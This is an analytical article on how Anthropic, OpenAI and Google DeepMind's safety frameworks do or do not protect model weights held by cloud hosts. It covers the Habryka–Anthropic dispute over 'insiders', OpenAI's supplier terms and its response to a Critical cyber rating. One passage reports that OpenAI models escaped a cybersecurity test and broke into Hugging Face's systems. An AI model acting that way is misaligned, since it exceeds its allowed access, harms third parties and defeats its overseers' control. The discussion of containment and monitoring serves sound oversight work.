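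He also rejected Anthropic's reason for the change, that theft contributes little to the risks ASL-3 addresses. He argued that a hostile or less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, and that the ASL-3 standard had to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, including much more capable ones. The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had been breaching the older rule before changing it. He had no direct evidence and offered innocent explanations, for example that Anthropic had met the stricter rule with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. He thought other developers' security commitments were worse.

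Greenblatt was writing about Anthropic's own employees, but his point about hacked insiders applies at least as well to a host. Anthropic had promised protection against criminal groups, and that includes a group that takes over an administrator's account at Amazon, whatever "insider" means.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, raised the problem of cloud hosts in a public comment more than two months before Habryka's post. A sceptic replied that cloud customers always have to trust their hosts to some extent. The sceptic added that developers and hosts use other controls to reduce the risk, and that the critics had not shown those controls to be inadequate. Habryka sent Anthropic an early version of his argument a month or two before publishing it.

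### Habryka's argument

Habryka notes that a model's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. He argues that Anthropic promised to protect its models' weights against a kind of attacker that its hosts could easily become.

The best-documented step is that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists them among the attackers in scope, and the list has no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Habryka inferred that the promise covers those three. He considered one possible exception, for roughly ten non-state groups, which Anthropic limited to groups that can develop new attacks using zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker). He thought the hosts fell outside it, partly because stealing from their own data centres would not require such an attack, and partly because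 a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten.

His first reason is weak, because Anthropic defined the excluded groups by their capabilities, regardless of how they carry out a particular theft. Google has some of the world's leading security researchers and may well qualify. Anthropic's rationale, that its model would add little to what these groups could already do, also seems to fit hosts that develop advanced models. Habryka's better argument is the limit of about ten. Neither of the Anthropic employees who publicly replied to him relied on this exception.

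Habryka next argues that Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres. Amazon and Google openly host Claude. He inferred the number of sites from the many regions where each company offers the model, and assumed that most of them lack the extra precautions of high-security government clouds. This is reasonable, although a region where customers can use Claude need not contain a copy of it. The inference is weakest for Microsoft, where he relied on that day's announcement. Microsoft also sells Claude models that run on Anthropic's infrastructure, so its catalogue can list Claude even if the weights are not in a Microsoft building.

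The rest of the argument is almost entirely inference. Habryka imagined a senior executive at a host ordering the company's espionage team to obtain the weights. The host controls the buildings and keeps the entry records, so the team could get almost unlimited access to the machines. He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras on site or entry logs that the host could not alter. Anthropic listed audit logs among the controls partners must have, but did not specify who can read them or whether they cover physical entry.

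The last step in Habryka's argument is that a competent team with this access could copy the weights without much difficulty. He based this partly on how hard it is in general to protect a running computer from someone with unrestricted physical access. He also cited *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on confidential computing by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs. He wrote that most of the measures in the paper are not standard practice in data centres. He took its framing, and its publication in June 2025, as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts did not fully comply with those measures.

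The paper only partly supports this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic confirm that the weights must be decrypted while a model runs, and they list physical attacks among the risks that remain even with confidential computing. Both points support Habryka's argument. But the paper is a design guide and contains no audit of Anthropic's hosts. It also connects confidential computing with RAND's SL4 and SL5, while the ASL-3 standard is closer to SL3. Anthropic could have published it to prepare for a later standard, and a host without confidential computing might still meet the current one.

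Amazon may also have been closer to the paper's recommendations than Habryka assumed. A commenter on his post pointed to the Nitro System, the technology underlying the machines AWS rents out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed Nitro to prevent its own operators from gaining any access, AWS's service terms include that guarantee, and a third party has verified it. The guarantee protects whoever rents the machine, but Amazon operates Bedrock itself, so it is less clear that the guarantee protects Anthropic's weights from Amazon. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also treat AI chips as a separate problem, because protection on the main processor does not automatically extend to them.

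Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He guessed in a postscript that the Microsoft deal made the violation much worse, because Microsoft's data centres have a reputation for weaker security than Amazon's or Google's and a wider range of attackers might get in. He gave no evidence for this and said he was not at all confident in it. Concern about the deal from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had prompted Habryka to publish.

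Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had published a specific promise and was doing something incompatible with it. He hoped that if more people recognised this, they would push for forms of governance that don't rely on companies to police themselves. He didn't think Anthropic had been especially reckless, and he wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, a company has less reason to spend $100 billion on training it, and outsiders can use a stolen copy to check whether a secretly developed model threatens them.

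### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, thanked Habryka for holding the company accountable. He wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named and had never announced that it would treat them differently. Clinton agreed that if it had, it would have been in violation. He added that Anthropic would eventually "do so for ASL-4+", which is ambiguous but probably means that it would extend its stricter future protections to hosts as well. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

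Clinton's answer made clear that the standard covers cloud-hosted copies. The policy required Anthropic to document how those copies would meet the standard. Clinton went further and said the protections were in place for them, but he gave no details that an outsider could check.

Habryka understood Clinton to mean that no host could extract the weights even if its own executives wanted to. He agreed that this would put Anthropic in compliance but was sceptical of a bare assurance, so he emailed Clinton to ask whether he had understood correctly. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied very briefly that the May change excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

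Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also wrote publicly that the scenario was out of scope. He said the policy's entry for 14 May made this clear, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with their own executives' approval, and he thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft until AI was far more capable.

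So far the two replies are consistent. Anthropic can apply one standard everywhere, as Clinton wrote, and that standard can exclude certain attackers, as Karnofsky wrote. But anyone who read only Clinton's public comment could easily conclude, as Habryka did, that Anthropic was promising to stop the attack.

### Who counts as an insider

The dispute now depended on the meaning of "insider" in footnote 11. The footnote sorts insiders by their access but doesn't define the term.

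Habryka read "insiders" as Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors, so the exclusion would not cover a host's staff. The wording of Anthropic's policy mostly supports him. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers, and in the change log Anthropic mentions only "employees" when it justifies the exclusion. The baseline ASL-2 standard also covers insider risk under "Workforce" and vendors separately under "Supply chain".

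Habryka also reported that he had discussed the question with roughly five to fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that nobody outside Anthropic found the broader reading natural. Answers from Claude and Google's Gemini also supported his view. This is weak evidence, since Habryka chose the people and wrote the questions. Gemini's answer did mention the third-party environments clause, which is the part of the standard that deals directly with hosts. Neither Habryka's original argument nor the Anthropic replies had relied on that clause.

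Karnofsky thought of insiders as people with authorised access, whoever employs them. He had searched the web for "insider risk" and found a page by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He considered this a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and because a company already has an interest in keeping the group small and vetting its members. The footnote partly supports him, since it classifies insiders by access and doesn't mention an employer. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights is inconclusive. Another commenter found that it gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies there are others, but almost always discusses only employees.

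Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the "sophisticated" category, but he and the people he had asked expected it to contain 50 to 100. He did not explain how he reached either figure, so both are best read as rough guesses. If they are roughly right, Anthropic had excluded at least 20 times as many potential thieves as a reader would expect, and many of them worked for its competitors. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought that most people who met the definition would be inside Anthropic, and he doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights.

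Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different people. Habryka was counting everyone who could physically reach or log in to a machine that processes the weights, which is what the footnote's wording suggests. Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wrote that he wasn't sure, "even after asking around", why the footnote was worded as it was.

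This narrows the exclusion considerably. A data-centre technician may service a machine that runs Claude every week without having permission to open the weights.

| Person at the host | Habryka's reading | Footnote's wording, if hosts' staff are insiders | Karnofsky's later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with authorised access to the weights | In scope if acting for an espionage team | Excluded | Excluded |
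| Technician with access to the machines but not authorised access to the weights | In scope if acting for an espionage team | Excluded | In scope |
| Executive who orders a theft | In scope | Excluded if the executive can get access to the machines | Depends on whether the executive has authorised access to the weights |

None of the three readings fully covers Northgate's technician, who used an administrator account to copy Larkspur's weights and sell them. On Habryka's reading, the technician isn't an insider, but a lone thief isn't obviously a corporate espionage team or a criminal group, so Larkspur would have to rely on the general promise to stop "most attackers". On Karnofsky's later reading, the answer depends on whether the administrator account came with permission to handle the weights, which Northgate and Larkspur would know but the public would not.

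Karnofsky's explanation also makes the Anthropic replies harder to reconcile. If the May change excludes only people with authorised access to the weights, it does not answer Habryka's concern about a team that relies on physical access instead. Anthropic would then need to show that its hosts' controls could stop such a team. Karnofsky made roughly this claim. He said that partners' employees were in scope if they could reach the machines but lacked authorised access to the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He guessed that they would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, though he wasn't personally confident of that. He added that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

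Habryka thought that this put Anthropic back in violation, since most people in his scenario would have no authorised access. He was also surprised that anyone at Google, Amazon or Microsoft had such access. He asked whether Anthropic would not consider it a security incident if a chief executive such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella had access and downloaded Claude to study its design. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could still treat a theft as an incident even if the thief was outside the scope of ASL-3. Habryka accepted this and agreed that permission to access weights differs from permission to move them to another machine. He still thought that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had the opportunity and a motive to take them, and Karnofsky had nothing more to add.

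### Whether a host would try

Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of the theft. He gave about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He based neither number on data. The year ended in November 2026, but there is little basis for judging whether he was right, because a host that had considered a theft, or carried one out undetected, would leave no public record.

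Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, dismissed the idea in a Twitter discussion. He argued that Microsoft would lose far more market value if caught than it could gain from the theft, which would almost certainly be a felony, perhaps under American trade-secret law. He said executives would go to prison, prosecutors would probably charge the company, and the damage would be permanent. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team for attacking its own American customers at about zero.

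Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely at the time, but thought this could change within months. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, from which he thought the company had less to gain. He asked Hodak to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude would raise its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of being caught was below 10%.

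The expected gain in this example is 30% × 10% = 3% of Microsoft's value. If the chance of being caught is exactly 10%, the expected loss equals that gain when being caught would cost Microsoft 30% of its value. A theft would therefore be profitable, on average, if exposure cost less than that. If exposure also wiped out the gain, the expected gain would fall to 2.7% and the break-even loss to 27%.

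The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught. A loss of 15% is enough to cancel the original 3% gain if that chance is 20%, and a loss of 6% is enough if it is 50%. A theft that involved executives, a specialist team and altered records would require many people to keep quiet, so 10% may be too low an estimate of the chance of discovery. The assumed benefit is also uncertain, because a stolen copy of Claude might not give Microsoft a better model than Anthropic's next one.

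The calculation also treats the company as the decision-maker. An executive who approved the theft would risk prison, while most of the gain would go to shareholders, so a bet that looked profitable for Microsoft could still be terrible for the executive. This is the strongest part of Hodak's objection. Volkswagen is evidence that such incentives sometimes fail to deter executives, but not of how often they fail.

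Even if Hodak was right about the odds, Anthropic could still have been in breach, because it had promised to be highly protected against most attackers' *attempts* to steal the weights, however unlikely those attempts were. Habryka noted that the policy contains no exemption for attackers who lack a strong motive. He also found it strange to promise protection against corporate espionage teams but exclude the three companies with the best access and an unusually strong reason to want the weights.

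Karnofsky's better defence was that a theft by Google would not noticeably increase the danger from individual terrorists and small groups, which was his main worry for models at this level. Such a theft might increase that danger with more capable models, but for these he thought it was enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers. Habryka called this a reasonable position and did not object to a policy that didn't try to stop major American competitors, but he wanted Anthropic to state that limit in the policy.

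### The proposed fixes and the policy rewrite

Habryka proposed three ways to bring the policy back into line with Anthropic's practice. He most wanted Anthropic to add an explicit exception for major cloud hosts. Failing that, it could replace "insider" with another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at the very least define the term. Any of these changes would have made clear which thefts Anthropic was not promising to prevent, though none would have made the weights harder to steal.

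Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage to better match the threats he considered important. He also took the episode as further evidence that including such specific detail was probably a bad idea, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk most.

The next version was closer to that second thought than to any of Habryka's proposals. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the list of attackers and the footnote on insiders. The new policy still uses "insiders" without defining it. One passage refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests a group wider than Anthropic's employees, and another counts AI systems as insiders.

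### What the dispute settled

Clinton's reply largely settled what version 2.2 covered. Clinton, a senior security official, said that the ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud deployment and accepted that an exception for a host would have been a violation. The dispute also showed that the footnote could not be taken at face value, since an Anthropic employee defending the policy had understood it differently from how it was written.

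The discussion did not settle whether Anthropic was in breach. That depended on how well each host's controls would withstand the host's own staff, and no participant had published evidence about this. Anthropic also gave no official definition of "insider", since Karnofsky was speaking only for himself. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading and offered to bet on it. Karnofsky remained unconvinced but was not confident either.

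In their public replies, Clinton and Karnofsky also did not say whether Anthropic's contracts passed its security commitments on to its hosts. Neither mentioned a term requiring a host to restrict its own staff or a right for Anthropic to inspect the host's logs. Habryka had no way to compel an answer, and Anthropic withdrew the disputed wording three months later.

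## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework

Neither of OpenAI's two safety frameworks has a counterpart to the clause on third-party environments that Anthropic dropped. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to vet suppliers and secure data centres, but it doesn't mention cloud hosts. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has one sentence about "hosting infrastructure". OpenAI also has a more specific set of standard contract terms that would give it real power over a host, but it is unclear whether any host has accepted them.

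### Which models need the security controls

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For example, helping a novice make a known biological weapon is High, while enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one is Critical.

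A High rating in any of the three categories triggers the same security controls. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place by a model's external release, but it must apply the security controls during development. The earlier deadline makes sense because a model can be stolen before it is released. For self-improvement, the security controls are the only safeguard that a High rating requires. Since February 2026, OpenAI has been selling models that it treats as High in cybersecurity, so these controls should already be in force.

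The Preparedness Framework lists no controls for models at the Critical level. Instead, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

### What the controls require of suppliers

An appendix lists the controls for High models under six headings, from threat modelling to audits. OpenAI commits to limit access to what each job needs, require multi-factor authentication, encrypt data, monitor its logs around the clock and hire testers to attack its defences. Most of this is good practice for any technology company. Model weights aren't in the list, and the framework mentions them only where OpenAI discusses releasing them. The controls protect "frontier AI model access" and "critical resources", which presumably include the weights.

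OpenAI does not name a cloud host in the framework. The word "cloud" appears only in the name of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose future standards OpenAI might adopt. The requirement for layered defences, which include "physical and datacenter security", could still apply to hosts. OpenAI writes on its security page that the infrastructure serving its products runs on "trusted cloud providers", so a requirement that applied only to buildings OpenAI owns would not cover most of the machines that serve its customers.

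OpenAI also requires "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers and software libraries". A cloud host is a third-party supplier, so on a plain reading OpenAI has to keep checking Microsoft and Amazon. However, the requirement is under the heading "Software Supply Chain Integrity", next to a rule about buying hardware and software from reputable sources. It seems mainly meant to keep out tampered products, and it doesn't specify what OpenAI should check or what happens if a supplier falls short.

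The audit requirement has a similar gap. Third-party auditors must regularly validate OpenAI's "security controls and practices", and OpenAI promises to summarise the findings publicly. But an auditor could meet this requirement by examining OpenAI's own accounts and procedures without visiting a host's data centre.

It is also slightly unclear how binding the list is. OpenAI introduces the whole appendix as illustrative and warns against treating its safeguards as definitive. But it opens the security list with "We will require the following practices for High capability models", and the table of thresholds refers to that list as the High standard. The specific wording should probably prevail over the general disclaimer. The disclaimer better fits the appendix's other two lists, which OpenAI presents as options.

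The framework probably covers hosted copies, because the controls apply to High models wherever they run. It has no flow-down requirement, so OpenAI can vet a supplier without putting any security duty in the contract. If Larkspur had adopted OpenAI's list, it would have had to check on Northgate, but it could have accepted an arrangement in which one technician had access to the weights. OpenAI requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, but it says only that additional approvals "may" be necessary for access to a model.

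One procedure in the framework could require OpenAI to examine a particular host. OpenAI must reassess an existing model when a significant change in how it deploys the model means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Offering a model on Amazon's cloud for the first time could be such a change. If so, OpenAI would have to list the ways that deployment could lead to severe harm and match each to security controls. But OpenAI's examples of significant changes are releasing the weights, letting customers retrain the model and adding major features, and do not include a new host. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

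Enforcement is also internal and gives OpenAI no remedy against a host. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, although the board can reverse that decision. Employees can report suspected breaches. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

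### Criticism of the security list

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. In ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who later raised the problem of cloud hosts with Anthropic, called the new version clearly better than the old one but too vague to be much of a commitment.

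He objected that nobody can work out how secure a company is from the principles on the security list, such as "zero trust" and "least privilege". He wanted OpenAI to specify which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. He also wanted evidence, such as the results of attempted break-ins by competent testers, and a record of past security incidents, which OpenAI had previously declined to share. He suggested a stronger principle, that even OpenAI's staff should find it really hard to download the weights. He added that other companies' frameworks were also quite inadequate.

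Stein-Perlman did not discuss hosts in that post, but his point about attackers is important for them. Habryka could build a case against Anthropic only because Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. OpenAI promises protection against "external and internal adversaries" without specifying how capable they might be. A Microsoft administrator must be one or the other, so OpenAI has not excluded hosts' staff, as Anthropic arguably did, but it hasn't promised that its defences would stop them either. Karnofsky concluded from the Anthropic dispute that including so much detail in the commitment was probably a mistake. OpenAI's framework avoids that problem, but its lack of detail makes it almost impossible to violate.

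The promised public summaries of audits partly address Stein-Perlman's concern, but he had read the passage promising them and thought it offered little visibility. A summary could meet the requirement without mentioning a cloud host.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its second framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as the safety framework that California's law requires, and as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework under the European Union's code of practice for AI models. That document may cover cloud hosts in more detail.

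OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is wider than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. OpenAI lists model weights among the "critical assets" that its security programme protects from unauthorised access, and says this protection applies to its frontier models generally, whether or not they have reached High. The framework's threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and its definition includes risks from storing models as well as using them. The security programme also follows ISO 27017, an international standard for cloud security.

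The more detailed entry on weights covers only "unreleased" ones. For these, OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. These measures partly meet the stronger principle that Stein-Perlman wanted. But "unreleased" is as ambiguous here as in the 2024 Seoul pledge.

The broader reading of "unreleased", which leaves out only weights that OpenAI has made public, is again more plausible. OpenAI applies the framework's processes for assessing and reducing risk to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. If "unreleased" meant "not yet on sale", the entry on weights would leave out most of the models that the framework is about. On the broader reading, the entry covers the copies of GPT-6 Astra on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. OpenAI's broader promise to protect model weights is not limited to unreleased ones.

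The same entry contains the framework's only reference to hosting, a statement that "access controls and inspections" protect the physical security of "hosting infrastructure". This is more direct than anything in the Preparedness Framework, and it naturally includes a host's data centres. If OpenAI carries out the inspections, it presumably has a contractual right to enter. But the inspectors could equally work for the host or for an auditor the host pays, and OpenAI may then only be describing what Microsoft and Amazon already do. The statement also describes a current practice without creating a duty to follow it.

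The framework is narrower on people and suppliers. OpenAI's measures against insider threats include screening and regular training, and apply to "personnel", which it defines as employees and contractors. An Amazon technician is probably neither. The term is clearer than Anthropic's "insiders", which is undefined. Anthropic used "insiders" partly to exclude people from its promise, whereas OpenAI uses "personnel" to identify whom it screens. OpenAI has still promised to protect the weights from the technician, who is an unauthorised person, but it doesn't claim to have vetted that person.

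The Frontier Governance Framework does not include the requirement to vet and monitor suppliers. Its examples of how OpenAI might learn of a safety incident are automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. They don't include a warning from a supplier, though a host would probably be the first to know if someone stole weights from inside it. The list isn't exhaustive, and OpenAI has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents.

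### How the two frameworks fit together

When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to OpenAI's legal duties. OpenAI regards the two together as describing its practices, and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

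The duty to vet suppliers is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself. The Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, mentions hosting but not suppliers. OpenAI could therefore delete the supplier requirement without changing the text it has designated as its framework under California's law.

The newer Frontier Governance Framework also requires OpenAI to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days and to review the whole document at least once a year. The Preparedness Framework has a yearly review too, but no deadline for explaining changes. The newer framework names the company responsible in each jurisdiction, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code. If OpenAI finds that it is not following the European code, it commits to draft and carry out a plan to correct this. Neither framework gives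 a cloud host any responsibility.

### OpenAI's contract terms for suppliers

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) comes closest to flow-down of any document OpenAI has published. It sets out standard terms that become part of OpenAI's contracts with suppliers of goods, services or software. The terms protect "OpenAI Data", meaning any information the supplier receives from OpenAI in connection with its work. They don't mention model weights, but a file of weights that OpenAI sends to a host seems to fit the definition.

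A host that accepted these terms would have to:

- approve each request for access to systems that store OpenAI's data, and review all such access at least every quarter;
- log every action by an administrator under that person's name, and give OpenAI the logs on request;
- control entry to its data centres and keep them under video surveillance at all hours;
- notify OpenAI within 48 hours of learning of an actual or suspected security incident;
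- let OpenAI or its auditor review relevant records and facilities, with reasonable notice;
- impose security terms at least as strict on its own subcontractors.

In the case of Northgate's technician, these terms would let Larkspur ask for the logs, see which administrator had opened the weights, and inspect the site without waiting for Northgate to admit to the theft. Northgate would also owe Larkspur duties much more specific than "reasonable security".

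The financial remedy is weaker. If a supplier's breach of the terms causes an incident, the supplier has to reimburse OpenAI for certain costs, such as notifying the people affected, running a call centre and paying for credit monitoring. OpenAI evidently had leaks of personal data in mind, whereas the harm from a stolen model would mostly be lost business and danger to the public. The main contract may provide other remedies, but it may also limit the supplier's total liability, a possibility mentioned in these terms.

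Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI's other hosts also may not have agreed to its supplier terms. OpenAI writes as though the terms apply to every supplier, and a section on "cloud infrastructure" deals with keeping OpenAI's data separate from other customers'. But some of the terms would be hard for a very large host to accept. For example, OpenAI could run its own security checks on the supplier's staff, and the supplier would have to warn OpenAI before any material change to its infrastructure that could affect the data. A company with many other customers would probably insist on its own terms. The document is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's hosts have flow-down duties.

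In its *Security Measures*, part of its customer terms, OpenAI promises guards, cameras and entry controls at "OpenAI facilities". On a natural reading, that phrase does not include buildings owned by Microsoft.

### What OpenAI wants from data centres

OpenAI described the threat from hosts most clearly a year before it wrote version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six security measures, including isolation between tenants, the customers who share a cloud, so that an attacker who controlled one tenant's account could not reach weights in another's. OpenAI also wanted protection from the infrastructure provider itself, writing that weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", or by attackers who bribe those people or misuse their passwords.

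This is almost exactly the threat that Habryka thought Anthropic had overlooked. The word "unauthorized" allows for some of a host's staff to have legitimate access, and Microsoft, as a licensee of OpenAI's models, may well have such staff. But OpenAI did recognise that the host could be a security weakness.

Despite the "must", the post describes goals. OpenAI introduced the six measures as "key investments for future capabilities" that would take research, money and commitment. It is fair to treat confidential computing as a future goal. OpenAI hoped the technology would keep weights encrypted until they reached a particular AI chip, but thought it was too immature for many large models and warned that the chips would have flaws. Treating the ordinary physical measures on the list as future goals is less convincing, because a developer could immediately ask a host to require two people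 for sensitive work or ban storage devices from data centres.

OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that AI infrastructure must be audited, because developers need assurance when they work with infrastructure providers. The same passage mentioned emerging standards from the Cloud Security Alliance and an American standards agency. The 2025 framework keeps the general audit requirement and repeats the sentence on emerging standards nearly word for word, but it omits the point about infrastructure providers, which had made it clear that the requirement applied to hosts.

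OpenAI made a firmer statement about data centres abroad. In a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of AI partnerships with other governments, it promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models and says, "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval." This rule appears to cover a local partner's staff, but the partner is bound only if its contract contains the same rule. OpenAI also does not explain how it would stop a technician who can reach the machines from accessing the models without approval.

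OpenAI also writes in that paper that some models may present risks under the Preparedness Framework that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". So it has publicly accepted that the framework can determine where a model runs, which supports the view that the framework covers hosted copies. OpenAI could therefore also refuse to send a model to an insecure host, and this may be its strongest leverage.

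| Document | What it contains on hosts or suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Data-centre security; vetting and monitoring of suppliers | Requirement that OpenAI sets itself for High models |
| Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Access controls and inspections at hosting infrastructure | Description of current practice, written to meet legal duties |
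| Supplier Security Measures (June 2025) | Logs, incident notices, audits and site reviews | Binding on any supplier whose contract includes them |
| Post on secure infrastructure (May 2024) | Weights out of reach of a host's unauthorised staff | Goal |
| OpenAI for Countries security paper | No access to models without OpenAI's approval | Public promise about partnerships abroad |

### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

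OpenAI had to confront the missing Critical standard in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. Separately, other OpenAI models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

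OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. These included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", but OpenAI didn't describe the enhancements or say whether they would apply at a cloud host. It planned to give "recommended" security controls to the outside organisations that test its models, whereas Anthropic had set requirements for its partners.

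On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had already made changes, mainly to its research environments, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It isolated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and added monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

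These measures are meant to stop a model from getting out, though some would also hinder a thief trying to copy the weights. They don't restrict the host's staff, who may control the building and the machines that run OpenAI's software. OpenAI did not mention hosts in the announcement.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) argued that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made these emergency safeguards permanent. For hosted weights, even that would change little, because the safeguards deal with a different problem.

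The new version had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026), in which OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. In that version, OpenAI had written that it expected, though it did not promise, to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not do so.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is harder to judge. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Read strictly, the promise required all development to stop until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it specified the new controls internally as it went along and continued only the work that met them. But when Astra went on sale through Microsoft and Amazon that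 month, OpenAI had published no Critical standard comparable to its list for High models.

OpenAI justified the release by addressing two dangers: malicious people using Astra, and Astra itself taking unauthorised actions. Theft of the weights arguably belongs under the first, since the thief would be a malicious person using Astra. But the safeguards OpenAI describes for that danger depend largely on its control of the service. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief would avoid most of these safeguards, so making them more effective for paying customers increases what an attacker gains by stealing the model.

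Later announcements did not fill the gap. In its 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI brought in METR and three other organisations to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is more outside scrutiny than the Preparedness Framework requires, but those subjects do not obviously include a host's physical security. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's approach as a combination of alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

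OpenAI has meanwhile asked governments to regulate hosts directly. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from 21 October, proposes that governments require developers, "inference providers" and others to secure the systems they control. It defines inference providers as services that host and run AI models, which would include Amazon when it runs GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. Under such a law, Northgate would be responsible for securing its own servers and administrator accounts even if its contract with Larkspur didn't mention them.

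## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google develops the Gemini models and owns the cloud that runs most copies of them, so it usually has no outside host to bind. But it also installs Gemini on machines in its customers' buildings, and its data centres hold other developers' weights, including Anthropic's. Google's safety framework has no clause about either situation, and its security levels are closer to recommendations than promises.

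### Capability levels and security levels

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches one when it could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for models that could cause significant but less than severe harm. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to give itself time to prepare.

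| Threshold | A model reaches it if it | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons CCL | Helps attackers with low to medium resources cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | 2+ |
| Cyber CCL | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Manipulation CCL (exploratory) | Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
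| AI research acceleration CCL | Has substantially sped up AI progress | 3 |
| AI research automation CCL | Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
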